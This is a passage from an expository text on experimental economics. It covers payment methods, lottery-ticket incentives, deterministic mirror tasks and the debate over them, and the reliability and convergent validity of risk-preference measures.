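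The two exceptions are weak evidence of an effect. Their p-values were 0.008 and 0.032, and neither would be significant under a strict correction for 12 comparisons. When 213 of the students returned six months later and completed the tasks under the opposite payment condition, their average choices did not differ significantly on any task. However, the professional sample was small enough to miss a modest effect. It had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.42 standard deviations, while the difference found on the list was 0.27.

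The size of the stakes may explain much of the disagreement with Holt and Laury's first study. The top prize on the list was €46.40 for investors and professionals and €11.60 for students, about 12 and 3 times the original $3.85, ignoring exchange rates and inflation. But Hackethal and colleagues paid for only one of the four tasks, so each row had a 1 in 40 chance of counting, compared with 1 in 10 for Holt and Laury. Allowing for this, the incentive in each row was about three times the original for investors and professionals and slightly below the original for students. Holt and Laury had found almost no difference between real and imaginary money at their original stakes.

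Stake size alone does not explain the results, since payment had a detectable effect on students, who had the least to gain, but not on private investors, whose stakes were four times as large. Confusion may have hidden an effect among the private investors, about 23% of whom switched back and forth on the list, compared with about 7% of students and professionals. Hackethal and colleagues suggest that payment may matter more in complicated tasks, and do not extend their conclusions to very high stakes.

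### Paying for every choice or for one

Paying participants for every choice changes their wealth as they go along, which can alter their later choices. In the earlier square-root example, a person's threshold for paying in the $10 task was about 77% when she had $2 but 69.9% when she had $10. After an early win she will look less risk-averse, although her utility function has not changed.

Holt and Laury required people to give up their first payment before continuing to the high-stakes choices, so that earlier winnings would not affect those choices. Everyone in the original experiment agreed. When Holt and Laury repeated the procedure in 2004, one student declined because she felt she had already earned enough.

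The original experiment also gave some evidence about the effect of winning, because participants returned to the initial stakes after the high-stakes round. Of the 46 people who had just won $77, 21 made as many safe choices as before, 11 made more and 14 made fewer. Across the whole sample, larger winnings did not predict a change in caution either. Harrison and colleagues caution that people may have repeated their earlier answers just to be consistent.

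Experimenters can avoid the problem by paying for one choice drawn at random at the end. If there are K choices and each is equally likely to count, an expected-utility maximiser's overall expected utility is

(1/K) × (EU₁ + EU₂ + … + EU_K),

where EU₁ is the expected utility of whatever she chose on the first trial, and so on. Each choice affects only its own term, so she should treat every trial as if it were the only one.

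This reasoning depends on the independence axiom. If a person prefers lottery X to lottery Y, the axiom implies that she also prefers a 1 in K chance of playing X to a 1 in K chance of playing Y, as long as what she gets when she doesn't play is the same in both cases.

Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility violates this axiom. Under this theory, a person with linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p² weights each increase in payoff by the square of the chance of getting at least that much. If she makes only one choice, between $3 for certain and a 50% chance of $10, the gamble is worth 0.25 × $10 = $2.50 to her, so she takes the $3.

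Now suppose there is a second trial on which she will have an even chance of $10 whatever she does, and the experimenter will pay for one of the two trials at random. Her choice on the first trial gives her one of these overall gambles:

| First choice | Chance of $10 | Chance of $3 | Chance of $0 | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 for certain | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.75² × $3 + 0.25² × $7 = $2.13 |
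| Even chance of $10 | 50% | none | 50% | 0.5² × $10 = $2.50 |

She now prefers the gamble, although nothing about the first trial has changed. A researcher who used this payment rule would underestimate her caution.

Harrison and Swarthout (2012) point out in *The Independence Axiom and the Bipolar Behaviorist* that many researchers who study risk claim people violate the independence axiom, but base that claim on experiments that pay for one choice at random, a method that assumes people obey the axiom.

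Harrison and Swarthout tested whether paying people for only one of many choices affects their measured preferences, using 348 students at Georgia State University. Some students made a single choice between two lotteries and were paid the outcome of the one they chose. Others made 30 choices, knowing that only one would count for payment. The prizes ranged from $5 to $70. When Harrison and Swarthout fitted a model with the same mathematical form as Buchak's theory, the estimated preferences differed significantly between the two payment rules.

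A single choice reveals very little about one person, so the researchers had to combine choices from many people and use statistical models to allow for differences between them. Their result depends partly on how well those models work. Earlier evidence is divided. *Incentives in Experiments*, a set of slides by Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2014), lists five publications in which random payment worked as intended and three in which it failed.

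In *Eliciting Risk Preferences Using Choice Lists*, Freeman, Halevy and Kneeland found that online workers chose a risky lottery over a sure payment more often when the choice was part of a list than when it stood alone, a difference in the same direction as the example above. Experiments that use lists like Holt and Laury's may therefore make people look less cautious than they would be in a single decision.

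Random payment can still work for people who do not maximise expected utility. Healy, in *Explaining the BDM*, notes that it is enough that they never choose a dominated gamble, unless they also reduce compound lotteries. Reducing a compound lottery means multiplying the chances at each stage and considering only the overall probabilities of the final payoffs. The person in the example changed her mind because she reduced the lottery. If she had considered each trial separately, she would have taken the $3 both times.

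A risk-neutral person obeys the independence axiom, so she makes the same choices whether the experimenter pays for one randomly chosen trial or all of them. But the payment method may change how far other people appear to depart from her choices. Random payment also weakens the incentive to choose carefully. In the fifth row of Holt and Laury's original list, choosing the safer lottery lowers expected earnings by 17.5 cents if that row is certain to count, but by less than 2 cents if it has only a 1 in 10 chance of counting.

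### Paying in lottery tickets

The binary lottery procedure pays participants in tickets, each of which adds the same amount to their chance of winning one fixed prize. This is meant to remove the effect of risk attitudes. The statistician Cedric Smith proposed the idea in 1961, and Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf first used it in an experiment in 1979.

Suppose each ticket gives a 1% chance of the prize. A person with t tickets has an expected utility of

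(t/100) × u(prize) + (1 − t/100) × u(no prize).

This is a straight line in t, whatever the shape of u, because the only outcomes are winning the prize and not winning it. If the number of tickets is uncertain, expected utility depends only on the average number. An expected-utility maximiser who wants the prize should therefore be risk-neutral in tickets, even if she is very risk-averse with money.

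The $10 task works the same way with tickets. Ruth starts with 10 tickets, each worth a 1% chance of $20. She has a 50% chance of winning 50 more and can give up her 10 tickets to raise that chance to 75%. If she keeps her tickets, her overall chance of the $20 is 10% + 0.5 × 50%, or 35%. If she gives them up, it is 0.75 × 50%, or 37.5%. Keeping them would leave her with a smaller chance of the same $20, so neither diminishing marginal utility nor an aversion to losing money would be a reason to keep them.

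Oechssler and Sofianos (2019), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, list the two axioms that the procedure needs:

- Monotonicity means that a person prefers a higher chance of the better prize.
- Reduction of compound lotteries means that she cares only about the overall chance of winning, and not about the stages that lead to it.

Expected-utility maximisers satisfy both, but so do some other people. Someone with Buchak's risk function who reduces compound lotteries will also maximise her expected number of tickets, because she always prefers a higher chance of the prize. Rabin's objection that the procedure reliably works only for expected-utility maximisers is therefore slightly too strong.

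The same axioms are enough if the experimenter also draws one trial at random for payment. A person's overall chance of winning the prize is then the average of her chances across all the trials, so she maximises it by choosing the option with the highest expected number of tickets on each trial.

### Do people become risk-neutral in tickets?

Selten, Sadrieh and Abbink (1999), in *Money Does Not Induce Risk Neutral Behavior*, paid one group of participants in lottery tickets and another in money for lottery choices and valuations. The group paid in tickets departed further from risk neutrality. The gap grew when participants had easy access to the expected values, so difficulty with the arithmetic is not a convincing explanation. According to Oechssler and Sofianos, experimenters largely stopped paying in lottery tickets after this result.

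Harrison, Martínez-Correa and Swarthout (2013), in *Inducing risk neutral preferences with binary lotteries*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a simpler design. They wanted a test that did not depend on the independence axiom or on how people behave in strategic games. Their participants were generally risk-averse when playing for money and significantly closer to risk neutrality when playing for lottery tickets. They also found a similar shift when people made several choices and were paid for only one of them. But an experimenter who scores choices against the risk-neutral benchmark needs people to be risk-neutral, and a shift in that direction can still leave them well short of it.

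Oechssler and Sofianos tested the procedure on 119 people at the University of Heidelberg. Each token added one percentage point to the chance of winning €5. Participants completed Holt and Laury's list, with payoffs of 40 or 32 tokens for the safer lottery and 77 or 2 for the riskier one. They also chose one of these four coin flips:

| Coin flip | Overall chance of €5 | Tokens for heads | Tokens for tails |
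|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 38 | 38 |
| 2 | 40% | 52 | 28 |
| 3 | 44% | 72 | 16 |
| 4 | 42% | 84 | 0 |

Under the two axioms, everyone should choose the third coin flip. Only 34% did, and 58% chose one of the two safer ones. On Holt and Laury's list, only 17% switched at the risk-neutral row, and 74% made more safe choices than a risk-neutral person would. These figures exclude nine people who switched more than once. Only 11 people made the risk-neutral choice in both tasks.

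Oechssler and Sofianos compared these results with five earlier studies in the same laboratory that used Holt and Laury's list with money. In those studies, between 15% and 26% of participants switched at the risk-neutral row. The distribution of choices with tokens did not differ significantly from that with money. In the published version, Kirchkamp, Oechssler and Sofianos (2021) add that a more detailed statistical model gives modest evidence of a slight shift towards risk neutrality.

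The incentives were weak. Choosing the safer lottery in the fifth row lowered the chance of winning €5 by 3.5 percentage points, worth 17.5 cents. But that row had only a 1 in 20 chance of counting, so the mistake cost less than 1 cent on average. A person who chose the second coin flip instead of the third gave up 10 cents on average.

People's similar choices with tokens and money have two possible explanations. People may treat tokens like money and apply their usual caution without working out the overall chance of the prize. In that case, they do not reduce compound lotteries, and the procedure fails to remove their risk aversion. Alternatively, their safe choices may have little to do with the value of money in either version, and they may simply prefer payoffs that are close together or choose near the middle of the list. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

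Another method that Oechssler and Sofianos describe is to pay people the average result of many draws from the lottery they choose. In the fifth row of the original money list, one draw from the riskier lottery has a standard deviation of $1.88, while the average of 50 independent draws has a standard deviation of $0.27. Oechssler and Sofianos report that when Niemeyer, Reiss and Sadrieh used this method with Holt and Laury's list, most participants chose as if they were risk-neutral. This suggests that many people can find the choice with the higher expected value when little risk remains, although averaging may also help by drawing their attention to expected value.

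### Mistakes that risk aversion cannot explain

In *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments* (2016), Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues used binary lottery payments in a task where many choices were worse than an available alternative, whatever a person's attitude to risk. They asked 298 students at LUISS University in Rome to make 36 investment decisions each, and paid each student either €14 or €4, depending on one round drawn at random.

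In each round, students divided an endowment between a safe bond and a risky asset, and the returns determined their chance of getting the €14. The risky asset returned nothing if the market was bad. Students had 60 seconds to decide and could try up to six amounts with a slider that showed the resulting chances.

For example, suppose the endowment is 3 units and the market has a 14% chance of being good. Each unit in the bond adds 29 percentage points to the chance of winning €14. If a student puts i units in the risky asset, that chance is 0.29 × (3 − i) in a bad market and (3 − i) × (0.29 + i) in a good one, capped at 100%.

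| Units in the risky asset | Chance of €14, good market | Chance of €14, bad market | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 86% | 88% |
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 64% |
| 2 | 100% | 29% | 39% |

Investing about 0.05 units is enough to guarantee the €14 in a good market. Investing more lowers the chance of winning €14 in a bad market and doesn't raise it in a good one. A student who prefers €14 to €4 should therefore not invest more, however likely a good market is. This conclusion holds even if the student does not reduce compound lotteries, so the main doubt about the binary lottery procedure does not apply here.

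Students often invested too much. Di Cagno and colleagues gave one group the probability of a good market and let them choose directly. When the bond paid a return, this group invested more than the best amount in 68% of their choices in the first half of the experiment and 55% in the second. Many of these mistakes were small. On average, students gave up 9.5 percentage points of their chance of €14 in the first half and 5.7 in the second, worth about 95 and 57 cents if the round counted. Students who first had to state the chances they were aiming for gave up more, about 14 or 15 points on average over the whole experiment.

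The best investment was usually close to zero, so students who chose carelessly would mostly have invested too much. A researcher who looked only at the amounts invested might have concluded that the students liked risk.

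## Control experiments that remove the risk

Researchers can rule out attitudes to risk by removing the risk. They offer a guaranteed payment equal to a lottery's expected value and describe it in the same complicated form as the lottery. *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity* (Oprea, 2024) calls such a payment a deterministic mirror. If people misvalue the mirror in the same way as the lottery, dislike of risk cannot explain their error with the mirror, and it becomes a less convincing explanation of their error with the lottery.

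In the $10 task, Ruth usually declines to pay $2 for a 75% chance of winning, although paying has the higher expected value. In a mirror of that choice, she would receive a certain amount either way, 50% of $10 ($5) if she declined and 75% of $10 minus the $2 ($5.50) if she paid. If she paid in the mirror but not in the original task, risk would be a plausible reason for her caution. If she declined in both, she would be giving up 50 cents in the mirror without avoiding any risk, and a researcher would suspect that she had trouble working out what the options were worth.

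### Complexity in choices between lotteries

Before anyone used mirrors, *Risk, complexity, and deviations from expected-value maximization* (Huck and Weizsacker, 1999) varied several features of choices between two lotteries to see which ones lead people away from the higher expected value. On average, people chose the lottery with the higher expected value in every task, even though the two values were close. They avoided risk only in some tasks. They also preferred simpler lotteries, and risk mattered more to them when the task was simpler.

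Someone who dislikes complexity may look risk-averse when choosing between a lottery and a sure payment, because a sure payment is as simple as an option can be. "Risk aversion" would then be the wrong name for her behaviour, but the behaviour would not necessarily be a mistake, since a person can have good reason to avoid an option she finds hard to evaluate.

Oprea describes later research that connects complexity to errors more directly. Enke and Shubatt identified features of lotteries that lead people to misjudge expected value, and found that the same features predict departures from expected value when people choose. A taste for risk would explain this link only if those features also made the lotteries more or less risky.

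### One hundred boxes

Oprea showed participants 100 boxes with money in them. The payment rule made the same boxes either a lottery or a mirror. The table shows both versions for 10% of $25.

| | Lottery | Mirror |
|---|---|---|
| Contents | $25 in 10 boxes, $0 in 90 | $25 in 10 boxes, $0 in 90 |
| Payment rule | one box, drawn at random | the total in all the boxes, divided by 100 |
| Payment | 10% chance of $25 | $2.50 for certain |

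To measure how much a set of boxes was worth to someone, Oprea used a list of choices between the boxes and a sure amount of money that rose by $1 from row to row. Suppose Ruth prefers the boxes to every amount up to $5 and takes the money from $6 upwards. Oprea would record her value as $5.50, halfway between the two amounts.

If the boxes are a lottery, Ruth may have made these choices because she likes long shots. But if they are a mirror, she chose a certain $2.50 over a certain $3, $4 and $5, which no attitude to risk can justify.

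The main experiment had 184 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person valued 12 lotteries and their 12 mirrors, and repeated two of each. Some people saw all the lotteries first, and others saw all the mirrors first. In ten of the 12 pairs, the lottery had a 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% chance of gaining or losing $25, and the mirror used the same percentage as a share of the $25. The other two pairs mixed gains with losses.

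Participants received $6, and one in five also received the outcome of one randomly chosen row. Any particular list had a 1 in 140 chance of affecting a participant's payment, so Ruth's $5.50 valuation of the mirror would cost her less than 2 cents on average.

Like the Columbia students who bid for lotteries, participants overrated unlikely gains and losses in the lotteries and underrated likely ones, the pattern Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992. This pattern was about 97% as strong with the mirrors. In each of the 12 tasks, the median difference between a person's answers for the lottery and the mirror was zero.

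Participants also appeared loss-averse in mirrors where they could not lose money. In one task, they chose between $0 and a set of boxes, half containing −$10 and half containing a gain. The mirror pays the average of the boxes, so a person who rejects it when the gain is $16 gives up a guaranteed $3. This apparent loss aversion was about 80% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries.

People who departed further from expected value with mirrors also tended to do so with lotteries. The correlation was 0.68 for the size of the departures, and 0.62 when Oprea counted only how far they went in the direction of Tversky and Kahneman's pattern. By Oprea's classification, 59% of participants showed the pattern at least as strongly in mirrors as in lotteries, 22% showed it in both but more strongly in lotteries, and 14% showed it in lotteries alone.

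Oprea concludes that the pattern comes largely from the difficulty of valuing lotteries, and that policymakers should not treat it as a guide to what people want. He claims only that lottery valuations are unlikely to reveal people's risk preferences reliably, not that people have no such preferences.

Difficult arithmetic does not seem to be the main cause of the pattern, because using 4 boxes instead of 100, and in some tasks $20 instead of $25, made little difference. Oprea suggests that people avoid the effort of thinking the problem through and settle for a rough impression. In both lotteries and mirrors, the pattern was stronger among people who decided quickly, gave different answers to the same question or did badly on a short reasoning test.

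Students who had more training and five times the incentives showed a weaker pattern in lotteries and an even weaker one in mirrors. Their pattern for gains and losses was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and their loss aversion was 54% as strong. How closely mirrors resemble lotteries therefore depends on who takes part and how much they stand to gain.

### Did participants understand the mirrors?

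Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and concluded that the experiment had confused people. Simonsohn summarised their case on the blog Data Colada.

Before valuing anything, participants answered the same four questions about a lottery and a mirror, each based on a set with $16 in half of the boxes and nothing in the rest. For example, the chance of receiving $16 is 50% for the lottery but zero for the mirror, which always pays $8. 75% of participants made at least one error. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of a mirror was its expected value, while median valuations of lotteries still followed Tversky and Kahneman's pattern.

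Banki and his co-authors also looked for incoherent answers, such as valuing 10% of $25 more highly than 90% of $25. About 21% of Oprea's participants gave such answers, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments. Even among those who answered every comprehension question correctly, 12.4% gave incoherent answers.

Some participants may have taken the mirrors for lotteries. Others may have answered carelessly, which can produce the same pattern because the correct answers lie near the ends of the scale. Suppose 80% of people value a mirror correctly and 20% pick an amount at random between $0 and $25:

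| Mirror | Correct value | Average random answer | Mean of all answers | Median of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of $25 | $2.50 | $12.50 | $4.50 | $2.50 |
| 90% of $25 | $22.50 | $12.50 | $20.50 | $22.50 |

Four-fifths of the participants made no mistake, and the rest had no particular bias. The means still make it look as if people overvalue small shares and undervalue large ones, but the medians don't show this pattern.

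In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) argues that the critics' result depends on their use of the median. Among participants who made no comprehension errors, the mean valuation of every mirror still differed from expected value in the direction of the pattern. The median hides this because about half of this group's answers were exactly right, and it does not measure the size or direction of the errors in the other half. In the full distribution, about three-quarters of the departures from expected value went in the direction of the pattern, for both mirrors and lotteries. The correlation between mirror and lottery valuations also remained about as strong.

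However, careless answers could produce all of these results. A random amount between $0 and $25 is too high nine times out of ten when the correct answer is 10% of $25, and three times out of four when it is 25%. It is too low just as often when the correct answer is 90% or 75% of $25, respectively. If people guessed, over 80% of their errors would therefore fit the pattern. If the same people guessed for both mirrors and lotteries, their errors would also be correlated.

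Oprea largely accepts this point. He counts noisy and inattentive answers among the shortcuts he wanted to study, while his critics call them measurement error. On either view, such answers are weak evidence of what a person wants. The remaining disagreement is about other experiments. Simonsohn argues that the errors people made in Oprea's task cannot explain the results of earlier experiments, because his task was much more confusing than theirs.

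Oprea has a stronger reply to the objection that people mistook mirrors for lotteries. The comprehension questions were meant to teach the payment rule, and participants had to correct each wrong answer before continuing. The error rate fell by more than half over the mirror questions. Only 46% of the wrong answers were what someone who thought the mirror was a lottery would give, and only 10% of participants made that kind of error on all three questions that could reveal it. People who made more comprehension errors also departed further from expected value with lotteries, which they could not have mistaken for anything riskier.

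A simpler test is to offer people a choice between $2.50 for certain and a lottery with a 10% chance of $25, or between $2.50 and a mirror that pays 10% of $25. Guessing would then push the results towards an even split instead of towards overvaluing the boxes. According to Data Colada, people in an experiment of this kind by George Wu took more risk with unlikely gains than with likely ones when the options were lotteries, but showed no such difference with mirrors. Only about half of them chose the 10% lottery, though. But Oprea cites an experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people made nearly identical choices with lotteries and mirrors.

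### What errors without risk say about theories of risk

Wakker (2025), in *Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality*, accepts that people can make the same errors without risk, but denies that this counts against the standard explanations of how they treat risk. Kahneman and Tversky's (1979) prospect theory describes people as judging gains and losses from a reference point and giving distorted weights to probabilities. Wakker points out that Kahneman and Tversky derived these ideas from general principles of perception. They compared reactions to money with reactions to brightness and temperature, and supported their account of how people value gains and losses with judgements that involved no risk. They would therefore have expected similar errors in mirrors, which involve no risk.

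Kahneman and Tversky did not consider the pattern rational either. They wrote that such departures from expected utility must have "normatively unacceptable consequences".

Wakker attributes part of the dispute to different meanings of "preference". Oprea uses the word for a ranking that reflects a person's own welfare, while economists usually mean whatever ranking the person's choices reveal, sensible or not. If Ruth values both the lottery and the mirror at $5.50, her answers are evidence against a preference for long shots in Oprea's sense. She still has that preference in the usual sense, and a model that gives extra weight to small chances may predict her next choice well.

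The pattern can be a mistake and still be useful to researchers. Wakker cites his earlier work with Bleichrodt and Pinto, which used prospect theory to remove these distortions from people's choices and estimate what they would otherwise want.

### Three ways to identify mistakes

*When Are Decisions Improvable* (Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues, 2026) compares mirrors with two other methods in seven experiments with more than 4,000 people. The paper defines a choice as improvable if someone with the same information, full knowledge of the chooser's aims and perfect powers of calculation would choose differently. An improvable choice need not be a mistake, because a shortcut that saves effort can be worth a small loss.

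In the main experiment, 999 people on Prolific chose between two bags of coloured tickets. In half the tasks the sure payment was $1 less than the lottery's expected value, and in the other half it was $1 more. A risk-neutral person would therefore choose the sure payment half the time. The table shows one task in each format.

| | With risk | Without risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $23 for certain or an 80% chance of $30 | $23 or 0.8 × $30 |
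| Scaled down | 20% chance of $23 or 16% chance of $30 | 0.2 × $23 or 0.16 × $30 |

The scaled-down task multiplies both chances of winning by 0.2. Under the independence axiom, this should not change which option a person prefers. But people choose the safer option more often in the standard task than in the scaled-down one. Economists call this the common ratio effect. In the versions without risk, the better answer is the larger sum, $24 against $23 or $4.80 against $4.60.

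Researchers can look for mistakes by testing whether people understand the options. Bernheim and colleagues asked participants to fill in a table with the chance of drawing each colour and the payment for it. Two-thirds did this before each choice, and the rest did it after making all their choices.

People who filled in the tables first chose the sure payment in 74% of the standard risky tasks. They chose it 75% of the time when their table was correct and 67% of the time when it contained an error. The common ratio effect was also larger when the table was correct, so misunderstanding the chances and payments does not explain either result.

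But this test misses some mistakes. In the tasks without risk, the same participants chose the smaller sum 11% of the time. For about a quarter of those choices, they had filled in the table correctly and only had to pick the larger of two numbers. Choosing between lotteries is harder, so a correct table is weak evidence that a person has chosen well.

Another method is to ask people how confident they are and treat low confidence as a sign of a poor decision. Participants who filled in the tables later rated their confidence in each choice from 0 to 100. When the choices involved risk, they chose the safer option 78% of the time if their rating was 50 or more, but 43% of the time if it was lower. By this method, taking the risk would look more like a mistake than caution would.

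Bernheim and colleagues then asked 600 other people why they were less than fully confident. For half of the risky choices, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option might turn out badly. A reason that implied a poor decision, such as not understanding the options or using an unreliable shortcut, was top-rated for only 22% of risky choices, compared with 52% of choices without risk. A person can be sure that a gamble is worth taking and still report low confidence because she may lose, so low confidence is poor evidence that she has made an error.

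The remaining method, used in Oprea's experiment, looks for the same pattern in tasks with objectively correct answers. Participants who had filled in the tables later chose the safer option in 76% of the standard risky tasks. In the matching tasks without risk, they chose the plain dollar amount over the calculated one 64% of the time, although the plain amount was larger only half the time. They also showed a common ratio effect of 17 percentage points with risk and 14 without. By this method, their caution would look like a mistake, but the confidence ratings suggest the opposite.

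### Why the match can be misleading

Risky and riskless choices were much less similar when Bernheim and colleagues made the absence of risk harder to overlook. The table gives results for the standard tasks. Its last two rows come from an experiment with 1,200 people that closely followed Oprea's payment rules and instructions.

| Version of the experiment | Chose the sure payment, with risk | Chose the plain dollar amount, without risk |
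|---|---|---|
| Tables after all the choices | 76% | 64% |
| Table before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Reminder that the task has no risk | 77% | 56% |
| Oprea's payment rules | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's payment rules and a reminder | 76% | 53% |

The tables that participants filled in before choosing suggest why. In 12% of the tasks without risk, people described at least one option as if its payment depended on the ticket drawn. They chose the plain dollar amount in 71% of the standard tasks that they misread this way, and in 53% of the others. Someone who mistakes a task without risk for a lottery will apply her usual caution to it. Her choice is then a mistake, but it isn't evidence that her caution with real lotteries is also a mistake.

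Oprea argued that comprehension errors mainly identify people who make little effort and use the same shortcuts in tasks with and without risk. Bernheim and colleagues reply that, if so, careful people should be less cautious with lotteries, but they were not. In the experiment with Oprea's payment rules, people who answered every comprehension question correctly chose the sure payment in 81% of standard risky tasks, compared with 75% for everyone else.

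This comparison is weaker evidence against Oprea than it looks. When people choose between two options and each is better half the time, guessing pulls the results towards 50%, so careless people tend to look less cautious. But on Oprea's price lists, guessing strengthens the reported pattern.

The choices without risk are better evidence. People with no comprehension errors were not guessing, since they chose the plain dollar amount 49% of the time and the smaller sum in only 8% of tasks. They understood the mirrors, which paid a certain amount, and valued them correctly but were still cautious with lotteries, so errors in valuing certain payments cannot explain their caution.

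A person can solve the mirror, which removes the risk, and still make a mistake with the lottery, because some difficulties may arise only when there is risk. Oprea cites work by Martínez-Marquina and colleagues, who gave people bidding problems with and without uncertainty. The two versions had the same solution, but overbidding was 20 percentage points less common when the value was certain.

People who know that a payment is certain may still doubt that they have calculated it correctly. Bernheim and colleagues tested this with another 375 people, who worked out the payments before choosing between two certain sums. When option A was worth less, people correctly chose B 93% of the time if only A required a calculation, but 84% of the time if only B did. The effect was much weaker when B was worth less. Some people seem to avoid sums they had to calculate, so a mirror removes the risk in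 the payment but not their doubts about their arithmetic.

An experimenter could remove those doubts by printing the answers. If the mirror of the $10 task showed that Ruth gets $5 if she declines and $5.50 if she pays, she would have little reason to choose wrongly. Printing the same figures as expected values in the original task would probably affect her choice less. Oprea notes that earlier experiments found little evidence that showing people the expected value affects how they value lotteries. Ruth might still decline because she dislikes the risk or, as Oprea suggests, because she finds it hard to decide how much the risk should matter to her.

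## Whether different tasks measure the same risk preference

If Ruth declines good investments because she has a lasting dislike of risk, she should also be cautious in other tasks. She should still be cautious six months later, and perhaps with her savings. Researchers have tested all three predictions on large samples.

### A task that cannot detect risk-seeking

Some tasks measure only part of the range of risk attitudes. In 1997, Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters introduced an investment game that is now among the most widely used tests. In the version that Hackethal and colleagues gave to investors, a person receives €24 and decides how much to invest in a project that returns either 2.5 times the investment or nothing, with equal probability. She keeps whatever she does not invest.

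If a person invests x of her €24, she ends with 24 + 1.5x or 24 − x. The expected value is 24 + 0.25x, which rises with x, so a risk-neutral person invests all €24. A risk-seeking person does the same, because investing more raises both the expected value and the risk.

For each investment, the table shows the guaranteed amount that each of three people would consider equally good. The risk-averse person values money at its square root, and the risk-seeking person values it at its square.

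| Amount invested | Possible results | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | €24 | €24.00 | €24.00 | €24.00 |
| €8 | €36 or €16 | €25.00 | €26.00 | €27.86 |
| €12 | €42 or €12 | €24.73 | €27.00 | €30.89 |
| €24 | €60 or €0 | €15.00 | €30.00 | €42.43 |

The risk-averse person does best by investing €8. The other two invest everything, so a researcher cannot tell them apart. Random mistakes also distort the results, because a risk-neutral person can only err by investing too little, and will then look risk-averse.

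A yes-or-no version with varying odds avoids this problem. Suppose each person must either keep the €24 or invest all of it, and the chance of receiving €60 changes from one offer to the next. The risk-neutral person invests when that chance is above 24/60, or 40%. The threshold is 63% for the risk-averse person and 16% for the risk-seeking person.

| Chance of €60 | Risk-averse | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking |
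|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | keep | keep | invest |
| 50% | keep | invest | invest |
| 70% | invest | invest | invest |

Offers above and below the benchmark are enough to tell all three people apart here because keeping the money is safe. They would not be enough in the $10 task, where declining is also a gamble. For someone who starts with $2, the square-root function gives a threshold of 77% and the square function gives 74%, both above the risk-neutral 70%. A risk-averse person and a risk-seeking person would therefore depart from the benchmark in the same direction.

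### Agreement between tasks

Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017), in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, gave 39 measures of risk-taking to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. Twenty-two were questionnaire scores for attitudes such as willingness to take risks with money or health. Eight covered how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The other nine came from behavioural tasks, most of them with real payments, including choices between lotteries, a card game and a game in which people inflated a simulated balloon.

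The behavioural measures were only weakly correlated with one another, with an average correlation of 0.08 after adjusting for age, sex and city. If scores follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.08 means that about 53% of people fall in the same half of the rankings on two measures, compared with 50% by chance. The behavioural measures had an average correlation of 0.06 with the questionnaires and 0.03 with reports of risky activities.

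Frey and colleagues then looked for a general factor of risk preference, similar to the general factor in intelligence research. They found one, but their model explained only 31% of the total variance, and the factor accounted for 61% of that share. The factor combined information from the questionnaires and reports of risky activities, but accounted for little or none of the variation in the behavioural measures. Someone's distance from the risk-neutral benchmark in a lottery task is therefore a poor guide to this general factor.

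The average of 0.08 covers very different tasks. One measure was how quickly people reacted in a traffic test, and another was how many times they sampled a lottery before choosing. Neither is likely to match a preference between stated gambles very closely. The tasks with stated odds had more in common with each other, and a separate factor captured some of what they shared.

Pedroni, Frey and colleagues examined the behavioural tasks more closely in *The risk elicitation puzzle* (2017). According to the University of Basel, the study used the same dataset, so it was not an independent replication. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Risk Preference is a Relatively Stable Personality Trait* (2017) reports that participants' strategies differed markedly between tasks, for example when the risk was part of a game instead of an abstract choice. People who change strategy between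 tasks can appear cautious in one and bold in another even if they dislike risk just as much in both.

Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) also found low agreement in a much larger synthesis, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which combined data on 579,114 people and 358 measures from 33 long-running surveys. The average correlation between behavioural measures was 0.20, higher than in Basel and Berlin. Correlations between different kinds of measure were about 0.1 or less. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a rule of thumb that two measures of the same thing should correlate at 0.5 or more.

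### Repeating the tasks

Frey and colleagues tested whether scores were stable over time by asking 109 of their participants to repeat all the measures after six months. The table compares their results with those from the surveys. The last column gives reliability, which is the share of the differences between people that is not random error.

| Type of measure | Agreement with others of its type, Basel and Berlin | Correlation after six months, Basel and Berlin | Agreement with others of its type, surveys | Reliability, surveys |
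|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires about attitudes | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Reports of risky activities | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| Behavioural tasks | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

With a correlation of 0.46, about 65% of people would be in the same half of the ranking both times. The general factor had a correlation of 0.85, so about 82% would be in the same half.

Part of the general factor's advantage comes from combining many answers, which lets random errors cancel out. Frey and colleagues point out that this does not always help, since the factor based on lottery choices was not much more stable than the separate tasks. They also checked whether questionnaires looked stable only because everyone gave similar answers, but scores varied about as much, relative to the average, on questionnaires as on behavioural tasks.

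Behavioural scores are therefore somewhat stable, but not enough to rank individuals dependably from a single session. The evidence for this is weaker than the size of the synthesis suggests, because few of the surveys repeated a behavioural task, and those that did usually waited less time between sessions.

### Correcting for measurement error

Inconsistent answers lower the correlation between two tasks even if both measure exactly the same preference. Suppose half of the variance in each score is random error. The tasks will then have a correlation of only 0.5, although the underlying preferences are identical. In general,

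observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of task 1 × reliability of task 2).

Ben Gillen, Erik Snowberg and Leeat Yariv (2019) proposed a way to correct for this by asking each question twice in slightly different forms. Healy, in *ExpEcon Methods*, explains the method. Write X* for a person's true score on one task, and suppose her two answers are

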